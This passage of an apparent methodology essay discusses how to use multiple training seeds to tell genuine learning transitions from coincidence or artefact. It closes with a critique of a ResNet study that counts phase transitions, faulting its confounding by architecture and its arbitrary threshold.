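In both cases accuracy changes an average of 100 steps after head 5 does. In the linked case the delay is always 100 steps, but in the unlinked case it ranges from −500 to 700 and the onsets have a correlation of zero. Only the onsets of individual runs distinguish the two cases. Five runs are few to test for a link, because a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten runs, 0.63 is enough.

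The comparison is impossible if the onset hardly varies between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues say their own early transitions may be too consistent to reveal any link with the formation of circuits. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes an extreme case, the sudden collapse of a language model's reward during reinforcement learning. At each learning rate that led to collapse, three seeds collapsed at the same batch.

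Researchers can then shift the onset by changing the training setup. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed at nearly the same point in training across three seeds, but that this point shifted predictably when they changed the batch size or context length. If the onset in a second probe shifts by the same amount under each of these changes, coincidence is unlikely, though a common cause could still shift both.

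Training runs with the same seed can still end differently. Ootani repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. This changed whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 cases, although the overall success rate did not detectably change. An intervention tested on one pair of runs with the same seed could therefore seem to work, or fail, because of rounding errors alone. Ootani first saw three striking effects in single runs, including an effect of thread count on grokking, but all three disappeared with more seeds.

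### What all seeds share

Repeating a run with a new seed varies only what the seed controls. Everything else stays the same, including the learning-rate schedule, the test data and the probe formulas, so an artefact from any of these will recur in every run. If five runs all show a jump, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the repetition doesn't help distinguish a reorganisation from such an artefact.

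In the Pythia runs, the directions used by trained classifier probes changed fastest around step 2,000, then slowed. This pattern was similar at every model size, but van der Wal and colleagues note that it roughly follows the learning rate. Fifty runs with similar schedules can't show whether the peak depends on the schedule. A few runs with a longer warm-up would be more informative than another fifty seeds.

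Changing the seed also leaves the scale of the initial weights unchanged. Das, Beneventano and colleagues varied this scale in a small image classifier, with ten seeds at each scale (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026). With one simple training method, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly at both scales. Running more seeds at a single scale would not have revealed this difference. The difference disappeared with a well-tuned method.

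*PolyPythias* includes extra runs of the 160-million-weight model that change only the initial weights or only the data order, so the effects of each can be studied separately. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study which kinds of text contribute most to learning at each stage. The same broad pattern appeared in both sets of runs, but changing the data order seemed to affect it somewhat more than changing the initial weights.

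### Counting transitions in image classifiers

Some researchers treat the number of sudden changes as itself a measurement. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) counted them in 75 training runs of three ResNet image classifiers, with 18, 50 and 101 layers, on four benchmarks. The runs used ten seeds per network on CIFAR-10 and five on each of the other benchmarks.

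The count depends on class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that lies between classes of image rather than within them. If $S_t$ is its value at measurement $t$ and $S_0$ its value at the start, a transition occurs whenever

$$\frac{|S_t - S_{t-1}|}{S_0} > 0.05$$

in at least one of four parts of the network. Jithendrakumar measured separability every five epochs for 50 epochs, so a run can have only about nine or ten transitions.

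On two benchmarks, runs with more transitions had much lower test accuracy. But the relationship nearly vanishes on CIFAR-10, and is no longer significant on CIFAR-100, when the comparison is only between runs of the same network:

| Benchmark | Runs | Correlation, all runs | Correlation, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
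| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted test images) | 15 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

Architecture is a likely confounder. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0%. The number of layers alone had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy, and predicted it better than the number of transitions did.

Jithendrakumar's main evidence for an independent effect is a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100 after controlling for depth. This calculation assumes that depth has a linear effect, but ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 both averaged 7.8 transitions on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.8 for ResNet-18. A straight line through 18, 50 and 101 layers can't fit that pattern, so some of the difference between the networks remains and looks like an effect of the transitions. Jithendrakumar does not claim an effect under the stricter comparison, which had only five runs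 per network.

The threshold can also make steady change look like a series of transitions. Suppose that separability changes steadily, by 4% of its starting value between measurements in one network and 6% in another. With a threshold of 5%, the first network has no transitions and the second has nine. With a threshold of 3% both have nine, and with 7% neither has any. Neither network changes abruptly, so the count measures only which one changes faster. ResNet-101's average of 8.7 means that nearly every interval counted as a transition, which fits steady change at least as well as a series of sudden reorganisations. Steady change would also explain why Jithendrakumar reports transitions at the same epochs in every seed.

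Jithendrakumar did not try other thresholds and no longer has the separability curves needed to try them. He points out that ranking the runs by their counts gives a similar correlation, but the rank correlation is unaffected only by threshold changes that leave the ranking unchanged, and in the example above a small change removes the ranking altogether. Jithendrakumar proposes to repeat the runs with the curves saved and, separately, to penalise rapid changes in the activations during training. If the penalty reduced the number of transitions without improving accuracy, the count would at most be a symptom of whatever lowers accuracy.
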